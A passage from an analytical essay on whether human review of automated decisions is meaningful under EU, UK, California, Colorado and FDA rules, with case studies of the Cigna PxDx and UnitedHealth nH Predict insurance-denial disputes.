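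The committee wants a dedicated AI law, though the government is free to reject the proposal. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the law would require anyone deploying a system with significant effects on people to disclose its use and explain its purpose. This duty would depend on the system's effect, whether or not a person took part, so a deployer could not avoid disclosure by adding a nominal reviewer. That makes the proposal a more promising fix than qualifying "involvement" with another adjective.

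### California's three questions about the reviewer

New regulations under California's consumer privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that uses personal information to "substantially replace" human decision-making on matters such as jobs, housing, lending, education and healthcare. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that wording.

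A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and has the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

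Suppose a large property company in Los Angeles scores prospective tenants. If a leasing agent meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the company's refusals. Otherwise the company must tell applicants about the system before using it and give them access to information about how the system produced its output. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for certain hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

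The leasing agent can therefore spare the company a whole set of duties. Two of the three conditions concern what the agent knows and is authorized to do, which the company can document with a training certificate and a job description. Only the condition about analysis concerns the individual applicant, and it doesn't specify how long the agent must spend or what to do if the file contains only the score.

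Many businesses fall outside the regulations because the privacy law covers a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, has no size threshold and also covers outputs that merely assist a person's decision.

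| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | California: privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | The decision is "solely" automated; a score counts if the decider draws strongly on it | There is "no meaningful human involvement" | The output "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| What a real review needs | A competent reviewer who can change the result and looks beyond the output | Under the draft guidance, an active and trained reviewer, before the decision applies | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |
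| What the deployer owes if the rule applies | One of three exceptions and, in most cases, human intervention on request | Four safeguards, with a near-ban for sensitive data | Notice, access and an opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| Minimum time per output | None | None | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; amendments under negotiation | In force since February 2026; guidance in draft | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

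Suppose a trained reviewer has full power to override the system but spends nine seconds on each file and agrees with the system every time. This reviewer ought to fail the California, British and Amsterdam tests, though the deployer would have the most room to argue in California, where the dispute would be over whether nine seconds can amount to analysis. A British regulator could also point out that the decision rested on profiling and ask for proof of genuine assessment. The Amsterdam judges would probably have asked what the reviewer learned beyond what the system had supplied.

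### Preparatory work under the AI Act

Article 6(3) of the AI Act gives developers a similar exemption. A system in one of the Act's sensitive fields, such as employment or education, is normally high-risk and so needs human oversight under Article 14. It is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions, and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment.

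A program that sorts job applications by language or finds duplicates would probably qualify, and a person would still assess the candidates. The exemption depends on the system's task, so an employer can't turn a candidate-ranking tool into a preparatory one just by having a manager approve its list. The Act also always treats a system that profiles people as high-risk. The bank's loan-scoring system profiles applicants, so it can't use the exemption however many employees read the scores.

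Tools that summarise or translate are harder cases. Suppose a university uses a program to condense each applicant's file to one page. The program makes no recommendation, but if it leaves out a year of serious illness, an admissions officer who reads only the summary won't know to ask about the bad grades. Whether the summary materially influences the decision depends on whether officers go back to the full file, which they are least likely to do when they have thousands of applicants.

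The developer makes this assessment itself, before the system reaches the market, and has to guess how busy its customers will be. Under the original Act, it must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendment would have removed that step. The law firm Taylor Wessing reported in January that the EU's data protection bodies advised against this because it would undermine accountability and public trust. Without a register, outsiders would have trouble finding out which developers had exempted themselves.

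### Published text and the responsible editor

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A local news site might generate eighty reports of council meetings a week. Readers lose the AI label but get a checked article if an editor compares each report with the minutes, and they get little in return if the editor only skims the headlines. The provision sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. The requirement of editorial responsibility is meant to discourage skimming by giving someone a reason to care about mistakes. It is a weak deterrent for an established newspaper, which is already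 responsible for what it prints, but it would matter more to an anonymous site where nobody is willing to take responsibility. The exemption covers only text, so a publisher must disclose a deepfake image even if an editor approved it.

### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that support clinical decisions. To qualify, a program must use medical information such as symptoms and test results to give recommendations to a healthcare professional, and it may not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

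A program that recommends an antibiotic might qualify if it shows the patient's test results, the guideline it applied and the data it lacked, so that a doctor could work through the choice alone. It would fail if it displayed only the drug's name, and probably also if its developer couldn't explain the recommendation in terms a doctor could assess. Providing such an explanation is a real obstacle for systems built on large neural networks.

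The exemption depends on whether the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, while Article 22 of the GDPR, at least as the Amsterdam judges applied it, depends on whether somebody actually did. A hospital could give its doctors so many patients that they accept all of the antibiotic program's recommendations unread, and the program would remain exempt, because the exemption depends on the developer's design and intent. In guidance from 2022, the FDA took some account of time by treating software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption, since a clinician in a hurry is more prone to automation bias and has little chance to consider other information.

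In January 2026, new FDA guidance loosened a different condition, that exempt software should offer a list of options. The FDA had reasoned that having to choose would make clinicians think. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A doctor can accept a single recommendation with less thought than a list requires, but adding two unsuitable drugs would give the doctor more to read without offering a real choice. The change makes the program's explanation more important, because a doctor who sees only one drug has to find any reason to prescribe another in that explanation.

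## Colorado's law: proving that a review was real and offering one on request

The Amsterdam judges expected Uber to show that its fraud reviewers had done more than confirm a system's output. Colorado has made a similar expectation law. If an employer lets a manager see a candidate's AI score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise. An employer that can't prove this owes a rejected candidate an explanation and, within limits, a second review by a person. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a court order currently stops the attorney general from enforcing it.

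### A shorter law than the one it replaced

Colorado passed its original AI Act in 2024. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care, but it never took effect. In May 2026 legislators replaced it with SB 26-189, which went from introduction to the governor's signature in thirteen days. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

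The replacement omits the 2024 Act's duty of care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains. The remaining duties are mainly to tell people about automated tools and to reconsider decisions that went against them. The 2024 Act would have given a bank a legal reason to look for faults in its loan-scoring system before they hurt anyone, whereas under the replacement the bank may first learn of a fault from an applicant it has refused.

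The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, employment, renting or buying a home, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It also covers a price or other term so unfavourable that it effectively excludes someone. Zweifel-Keegan notes that non-profits have to comply too.

The Act has large exemptions. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Colorado hospitals and other bodies under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the Act except when they act as employers. The Act covers work only if it creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes fraud prevention. If Uber suspended a Colorado driver over suspected fraud, as it did in France, the driver probably couldn't use this law.

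### When advice counts as influence

The Act applies when an output "materially influences" one of these decisions. To do so, the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

Suppose a property manager in Denver refuses an applicant after reading her pay slips, reference and tenant score of 540. If the score was one real reason for the refusal, the Act covers the decision, even though the manager made it and could have ignored the score. In California, the manager's own analysis might take the same decision outside the rules.

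It is hard to show that the score affected the outcome. The manager may say that the pay slips alone would have led to a rejection, and nobody can rerun the decision without the score. The applicant has no access to the manager's notes, if there are any. The Act expressly lets the attorney general create a presumption, which would settle who has to produce evidence in a case like this.

The Act mostly doesn't cover systems that only summarise or organise information for a human reader, provided they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exclusion can also apply to summaries that omit something important, like the university's one-page versions of applicants' files.

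A separate exclusion covers a general chatbot if no person contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if its acceptable use policy forbids using its content in one. The developer can meet the second condition with a sentence in the chatbot's terms.

But suppose a recruiter pastes fifty CVs into such a chatbot and asks for the best five. The recruiter intends to use the answer in a hiring decision, and the Act refers to what "a person" intended, not only to what the developer did. The better reading is therefore that the exclusion does not apply, and the employer owes its candidates the same duties as if it had bought a ranking tool. A separate clause exempts the chatbot's developer from documenting a use for which it never sold the product. If a court instead read "a person" to mean only the developer, employers could avoid the Act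 by ignoring the chatbot's terms.

### The hiring manager who saw the score

The attorney general, Phil Weiser, adopted rules under the Act on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article on recruitment, quotes the main provisions. Under the rules, an output is presumed to materially influence a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision.

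One of the rules' own examples concerns a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, because the manager saw the scores while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it if it has evidence of the manager's review. That evidence can include showing that the manager:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
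- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct a separate review
- had the expertise to judge the subject
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

If the manager gets a ranked list and hires the person at the top without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails because the employer has no independent analysis to show. This is true even if the manager had twenty years' experience and full authority to choose someone else.

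Most real hiring falls somewhere between those two cases. Suppose a manager has two hours to review work samples from eighty candidates. That leaves ninety seconds per candidate, barely enough to open the files. The employer could show that the samples were available and that the manager was competent, but the manager's calendar would undermine the claim that there was time to read them. The rules set no minimum review time, but they make time part of what the employer must prove. The tests in Article 22 and California's privacy regulations do not expressly do this.

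A manager's review can also be thorough but leave out the applicants the tool rejected. If the tool cuts 2,000 applicants to twenty and the manager spends an hour with each of the twenty, the evidence of review covers only those twenty. The tool's output alone decided the other 1,980 cases, so the Act applies to them on its plain terms, without any need for a presumption.

If an employer rebuts the presumption, the Act doesn't apply to its decision, so the employer doesn't have to explain the tool's role or offer a review. A successful rebuttal doesn't show that the decision was fair. As Staney points out, the presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

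Many employers, like the bank under Article 22, may find it cheaper to accept the law's duties than to fight the presumption. A prominent public posting, such as a link on the application page, can satisfy the Act's duty to give notice before using a tool. Employers must then send explanations, which software can largely generate, and review the decisions that people contest. Documenting twenty minutes of independent analysis for each of 2,000 applicants would take 667 hours. If a hundred of them asked for a forty-minute review, those reviews would take 67 hours.

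### Does agreeing with the machine prove anything?

The presumption drew the sharpest objection from business. In the October draft, it applied only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome" of the decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this condition confused correlation with causation. A trained manager who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption just by agreeing, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

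Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. If a tool and a manager each make the correct yes-or-no call on 90% of candidates, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% without either influencing the other. But a presumption only decides who has to bring evidence, and the employer has the interview notes and the calendar, which the candidate doesn't. An employer whose manager really did the review has to spend some time keeping records, which seems a fair burden.

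The adopted wording that Staney quotes no longer makes agreement a condition. Instead, it lists disagreement among the evidence that an employer can use in rebuttal. The change seems to have removed the phrase the Chamber disliked but broadened the presumption, since an employer that hires *against* the score now has to rebut it too. The Chamber had also asked the attorney general to make the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work the test of influence, but the employer still has to prove these.

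Crenshaw also objected to the draft's detailed requirements for review on request, arguing that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. The adopted rules kept detailed procedures.

The Chamber wanted the duties to apply twelve months after publication, or at least a grace period. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that tech, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight schedule at a hearing on 26 October. The start date stayed at 1 January, and the attorney general probably couldn't have changed it because the statute fixes it. His department had instead promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw fairly criticised as neither binding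 nor defined.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too lenient on deployers. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. They called the draft a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, made the same point at the hearing.

The broader presumption partly addresses that concern. But an employer can still escape it by rebutting it, and the employer is the first to judge whether the rebuttal succeeds. If an employer decides that its manager's review was good enough and so sends no explanation, the rejected candidate may never learn that there was a presumption to rebut. The employer's evidence then goes unexamined unless the attorney general asks for it.

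### Asking for a person afterwards

If the Act applies, an adverse decision starts several deadlines. Suppose an employer rejects a candidate on 1 March 2027 after a tool ranked her 140th. By 31 March, the employer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. If she asks for more information, such as the tool's name, its developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used, the employer has fifteen days to answer. If she asks on 5 April for a person to review the decision, the employer must confirm the request by 15 April and finish the review by 20 May. By then, eighty days after the rejection, someone else may well have been doing the job for two months.

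The statute defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws. The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data used and the main factors behind it. Developers don't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

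For the candidate, primary evidence would mean her CV, her work samples and perhaps the interview recording, not the tool's summary of them. A reviewer who read only the ranking and a list of its main factors would fail the test. The recruiter with the chatbot may also be unable to meet the requirement to understand those factors, because there may be no reliable account of why it chose those five CVs.

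The adopted rules say that AI "may not assist" in the review. A reviewer can look at the original output but can't have another model reread the file. The ban makes sense because a second tool may misread an unusual CV in the same way as the first, and two matching answers would look more convincing than one. But it also rules out software that could help a tired reviewer find a certificate on page nine, and it prevents the deployer from using AI to clear a backlog of reviews.

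Candidates need to know what to contest. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the rules in October, argues that an affected person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill also wanted records of what reviewers considered. The information that the Act guarantees may not be enough to find a mistake. The candidate would learn that the tool used her employment history, but not necessarily that it had treated two years of study as unemployment. If she finds the mistake, she can have the employment record corrected, but she has no right to have the score corrected, so she needs the human review to benefit from the correction.

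### What high volume could excuse

The Act requires review and reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. The adopted rules supply a "roadmap" for applying it, according to the title of a legal commentary that Staney links to. That should narrow disputes over its meaning but is unlikely to end them.

In a made-up example, a retailer uses a tool to reject 100,000 applicants a year in Colorado. The tool saves about $333,000, which is what it would have cost to have staff read each application for five minutes at $40 an hour. A proper review on request takes 45 minutes and costs $30. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask for one, the retailer spends $60,000 a year, less than a fifth of its saving, and would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable. The reviews cancel out the saving if about 11% ask. If a quarter ask, the retailer spends $750,000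 and would have been better off without the tool.

The Act doesn't make a deployer's savings the standard, but they ought to count. Otherwise the deployers that automate the most decisions would have the best excuse for limiting review. Requests for review could also become more common, since an applicant can have a chatbot write one in seconds.

"To the extent" suggests a sliding scale, so a retailer with too many requests to handle might lawfully refuse some, such as those from applicants who lacked a required licence. It might also decline to reopen a job it has already filled. But the limit shouldn't let a retailer keep all the reviews and shorten each to nine seconds. Nine seconds would leave no time to consider primary evidence, so it wouldn't be the kind of review the Act defines, however many requests were waiting.

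### Who pays for a discriminatory output

The Act creates no new right to sue, but people can still bring claims under existing state discrimination law. If an output materially influenced the decision at issue, the Act requires courts to divide the loss between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault.

Suppose a tool gives lower scores to applicants over fifty, and an employer ignores several warnings about it. A court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, so the developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The Act doesn't itself make either of them liable for the other's share. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may lose most of her award unless existing law gives her another way to recover it.

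The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, and only if the output materially influenced the decision. An employer that uses a tool sold for scheduling interviews to rank candidates can't expect the developer to share the loss. Under the Act, the employer also can't defend itself against a discrimination claim on the grounds that it used an automated tool.

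An employer that carefully documents its manager's independent work can use the record to show that the score did not materially influence the decision, which could free the employer from the duty to explain itself. But if the applicant sues for discrimination, the developer can use the same record to argue that it owes nothing, which could leave the employer to pay the whole award.

The Act voids any contract clause that would indemnify a developer or deployer against damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions in using automated tools for consequential decisions. If a vendor's standard terms made the employer cover every claim arising from the product, the vendor could no longer use them in Colorado to pass on its $60,000 share. Holland & Knight (2026) advises businesses to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

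The ban does not protect a customer who used the tool in a way the developer never intended or sold it for, provided the developer supplied the documentation the Act requires. The scheduling vendor could therefore still hold the employer to an indemnity. Both sides may also buy insurance, and the Act does not restrict ordinary commercial terms on other kinds of loss. Within its narrow field, though, the rule leaves the cost of a biased tool with the company best placed to fix it and the cost of careless use with the employer.

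### Waiting for a judge in Denver

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify, explain and review, and a court order currently prevents him from doing so. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued over the 2024 Act, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court in Colorado granted a joint motion from xAI and Attorney General Weiser to suspend enforcement. The order, quoted in *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), also covers any law that replaces the 2024 Act in that legislative session, and it bars the attorney general even from opening an investigation.

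The order lasts until fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI doesn't file that request until 28 days after the rulemaking ends. If the 28 days ran from the adoption of the rules on 19 November, xAI would file on 17 December. If the judge ruled the same day, the attorney general could begin enforcement on 31 December. A ruling that fast is unlikely, and in early December the rules were adopted but not yet final, so enforcement will almost certainly start after the law takes effect. Employers have in effect received some of the extra time the Chamber wanted, but they don't know how much. The quoted wording postpones enforcement but doesn't clearly excuse violations in the meantime, so keeping no records until the judge rules would be risky.

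Before suing, the attorney general must give a developer or deployer sixty days to cure a violation if he considers a cure possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030. An employer that had given a candidate only a nominal review could presumably cure the violation by reviewing her application properly.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week. That work includes checking whether employers across the state can prove that their managers read the files. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions he has brought and cure periods he has offered. This duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and expires with it, after two reports.

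## Physician approval of insurance denials

Colorado's rules can make an employer prove that its reviewer had enough time. Health insurers in many American states have long been subject to a simpler rule that a doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. But the insurer employs that doctor, sets the caseload and designs the screen on which the doctor approves a denial. Disputes over two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, show in unusual detail how this can work.

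### How a claim becomes a denial letter

An insurer can refuse to pay before treatment, when a doctor's office asks for "prior authorization". It can also stop paying during treatment, for example partway through a nursing facility stay, or refuse the bill afterwards. In a conventional review of a bill, staff enter it into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor working for the insurer, decides whether to pay. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay small bills without reviewing them.

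In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a shortcut that Cigna had used for more than a decade. Software checks each claim against a Cigna list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures the company accepts for particular diagnoses. Cigna pays if the procedure matches the diagnosis. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director who, according to former employees, signs denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. Each patient then gets a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

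As former staff describe it, PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI model, but that makes little difference to the doctor who has to approve its output.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica reviewed. That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, the equivalent of about 145 doctors working full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

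Cigna knew how fast its doctors worked, because it sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

A 2014 Cigna presentation shows why speed mattered to the company. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to about 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a conventional denial cost even $200 to process, reviewing those claims properly would have cost more than it saved. In that case, an enforced duty to read the file would have helped these patients mainly by making their claims too expensive to deny.

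It would also have meant paying for some tests that patients didn't need. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that the list let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that everyone benefits when insurers don't pay for unneeded care. That is a fair argument for automatic denials under a published list, but it doesn't justify a letter implying that a doctor considered the patient's case.

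Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In another reply, described in an interview broadcast by OPB, Cigna said the process left doctors more time for complex reviews and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used in-network providers. ProPublica's reporter agreed that PxDx approves matching claims automatically. But the 300,000 claims were denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

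Patients sued Cigna in California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let them pursue claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. He relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed a claim for wrongful denial of benefits and some plaintiffs' unfair competition claims, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

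Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask to represent a wider class by 29 October, and arguments over that request would run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. None of these rulings decides whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly.

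### The forecast and the nursing home

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

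The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle at 91. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. It says managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the claim about the target comes from the health news site STAT, which reported that it had seen internal documents. For a projected stay of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no room for judgement if the target applied to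 each patient, but they could have extended some stays and shortened others if it applied to an average.

UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to refuse coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour between about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 medical directors. A coordinator may approve coverage but not deny it. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, a medical director reviews the patient's clinical information individually and decides without relying on the tool.

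That is a better design than PxDx, at least on paper, because one person can approve coverage but only a doctor can deny it. But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary, though they have the final say on the schedule. If the tool projects twenty days, a coordinator might book a review for day 18 instead of day 25. A doctor may then read the whole file and honestly conclude that the patient can go home, a week before anyone would otherwise have asked. The tool would have influenced when coverage ended even though a doctor made the decision.

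An October 2024 Senate report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with nH Predict.

The courts have ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must produce. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota held that federal Medicare law displaced five of the seven claims. The other two, both based on the insurance contract, survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions. In this case, as in Cigna's, the lawsuit has been able to continue because the insurer promised that a clinician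 would decide.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process before suing. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got far enough to produce a final ruling. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so his decision is not a finding that UnitedHealth did either.

The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. These records could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. The order does not cover the tool's source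 code or resolve whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026). The company had asked to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing rates that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs' expert evidence was due on 14 October.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

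The complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate rests on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but it cites data from the health research organisation KFF on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans.

KFF's analysis of official data shows a higher appeal rate for Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. These figures cover all kinds of requests across many insurers, so they don't show whether the 90% claim about nH Predict is true.

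The figures also don't show how many of the 3.2 million denials were wrong, because nobody re-examined the 2.8 million that were not appealed. Of the roughly 380,000 that were appealed, a little over 300,000 were overturned, or about a tenth of all denials.

Two insurers can both report a 12% appeal rate and an 80% reversal rate even if 15% of one insurer's denials are wrong and 80% of the other's are. Suppose each issues 1,000 denials. At the first insurer, 150 are wrong, and patients appeal 96 of those and 24 of the correct ones, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. At the second, 800 are wrong, but patients appeal only about one denial in eight, whatever the merits. In both cases, patients could file 120 appeals and win 96.

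Denials that nobody appeals might be wrong more often than appealed ones, if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have added a missing test result on appeal. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials.

An unsuccessful appeal doesn't show that the denial was right, either. ProPublica reports that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna used PxDx to deny the claim. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor, who had apparently consulted his records, upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency. That was a poor reason, because he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months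 after the test.

Few people appeal when only a few hundred dollars are at stake, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, wrongly refusing a $350 claim costs the insurer an average of $17.50 in later payments, even if every appeal succeeds. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to spend much on getting the first decision right.

### Four rules and no minimum time

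Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require insurers to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has told insurers that they can use software to predict how long a patient will stay in care but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. Bills in California, Texas and Washington have also addressed automated denials.

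| | Who decides on a medical denial | What they must consider | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review it | The patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes | None |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | The requesting clinician's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | None |
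| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional | Much the same as in California | None |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision "wholly or partly" | Not specified | None |

A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds has not considered anyone's medical history, so batch approval of the kind ProPublica described would break the California rule. Under Texas's SB 815, an insurer could argue that software which flags a claim for a doctor's signature doesn't "make" the decision. But if the signature is a formality, the software has surely made the decision at least partly, and the word "partly" would have little effect if it didn't cover such a case. SB 815 doesn't stop a doctor who decides without the software's help from skimming the file.

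Insurers also face deadlines for answering requests. These protect patients from long waits, but they push a short-staffed insurer to review faster.

The state laws don't cover every health plan. Federal law displaces most state standards for Medicare Advantage plans, which is why Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. State insurance law also generally doesn't bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

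Stricter legal wording may also matter less than enforcement. PxDx ran for years while California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims and Maryland expected insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible. Maryland's regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply. Cigna's monthly scorecards were the best evidence of how its doctors worked, and a regulator that routinely asked insurers for such records could have spotted the problem without any new law.

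### Paying reviewers when Medicare doesn't pay

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In 2023 it made fewer than 400,000 prior authorization decisions, according to Potter. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for services including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulation and skin substitutes. Six private technology companies handle the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

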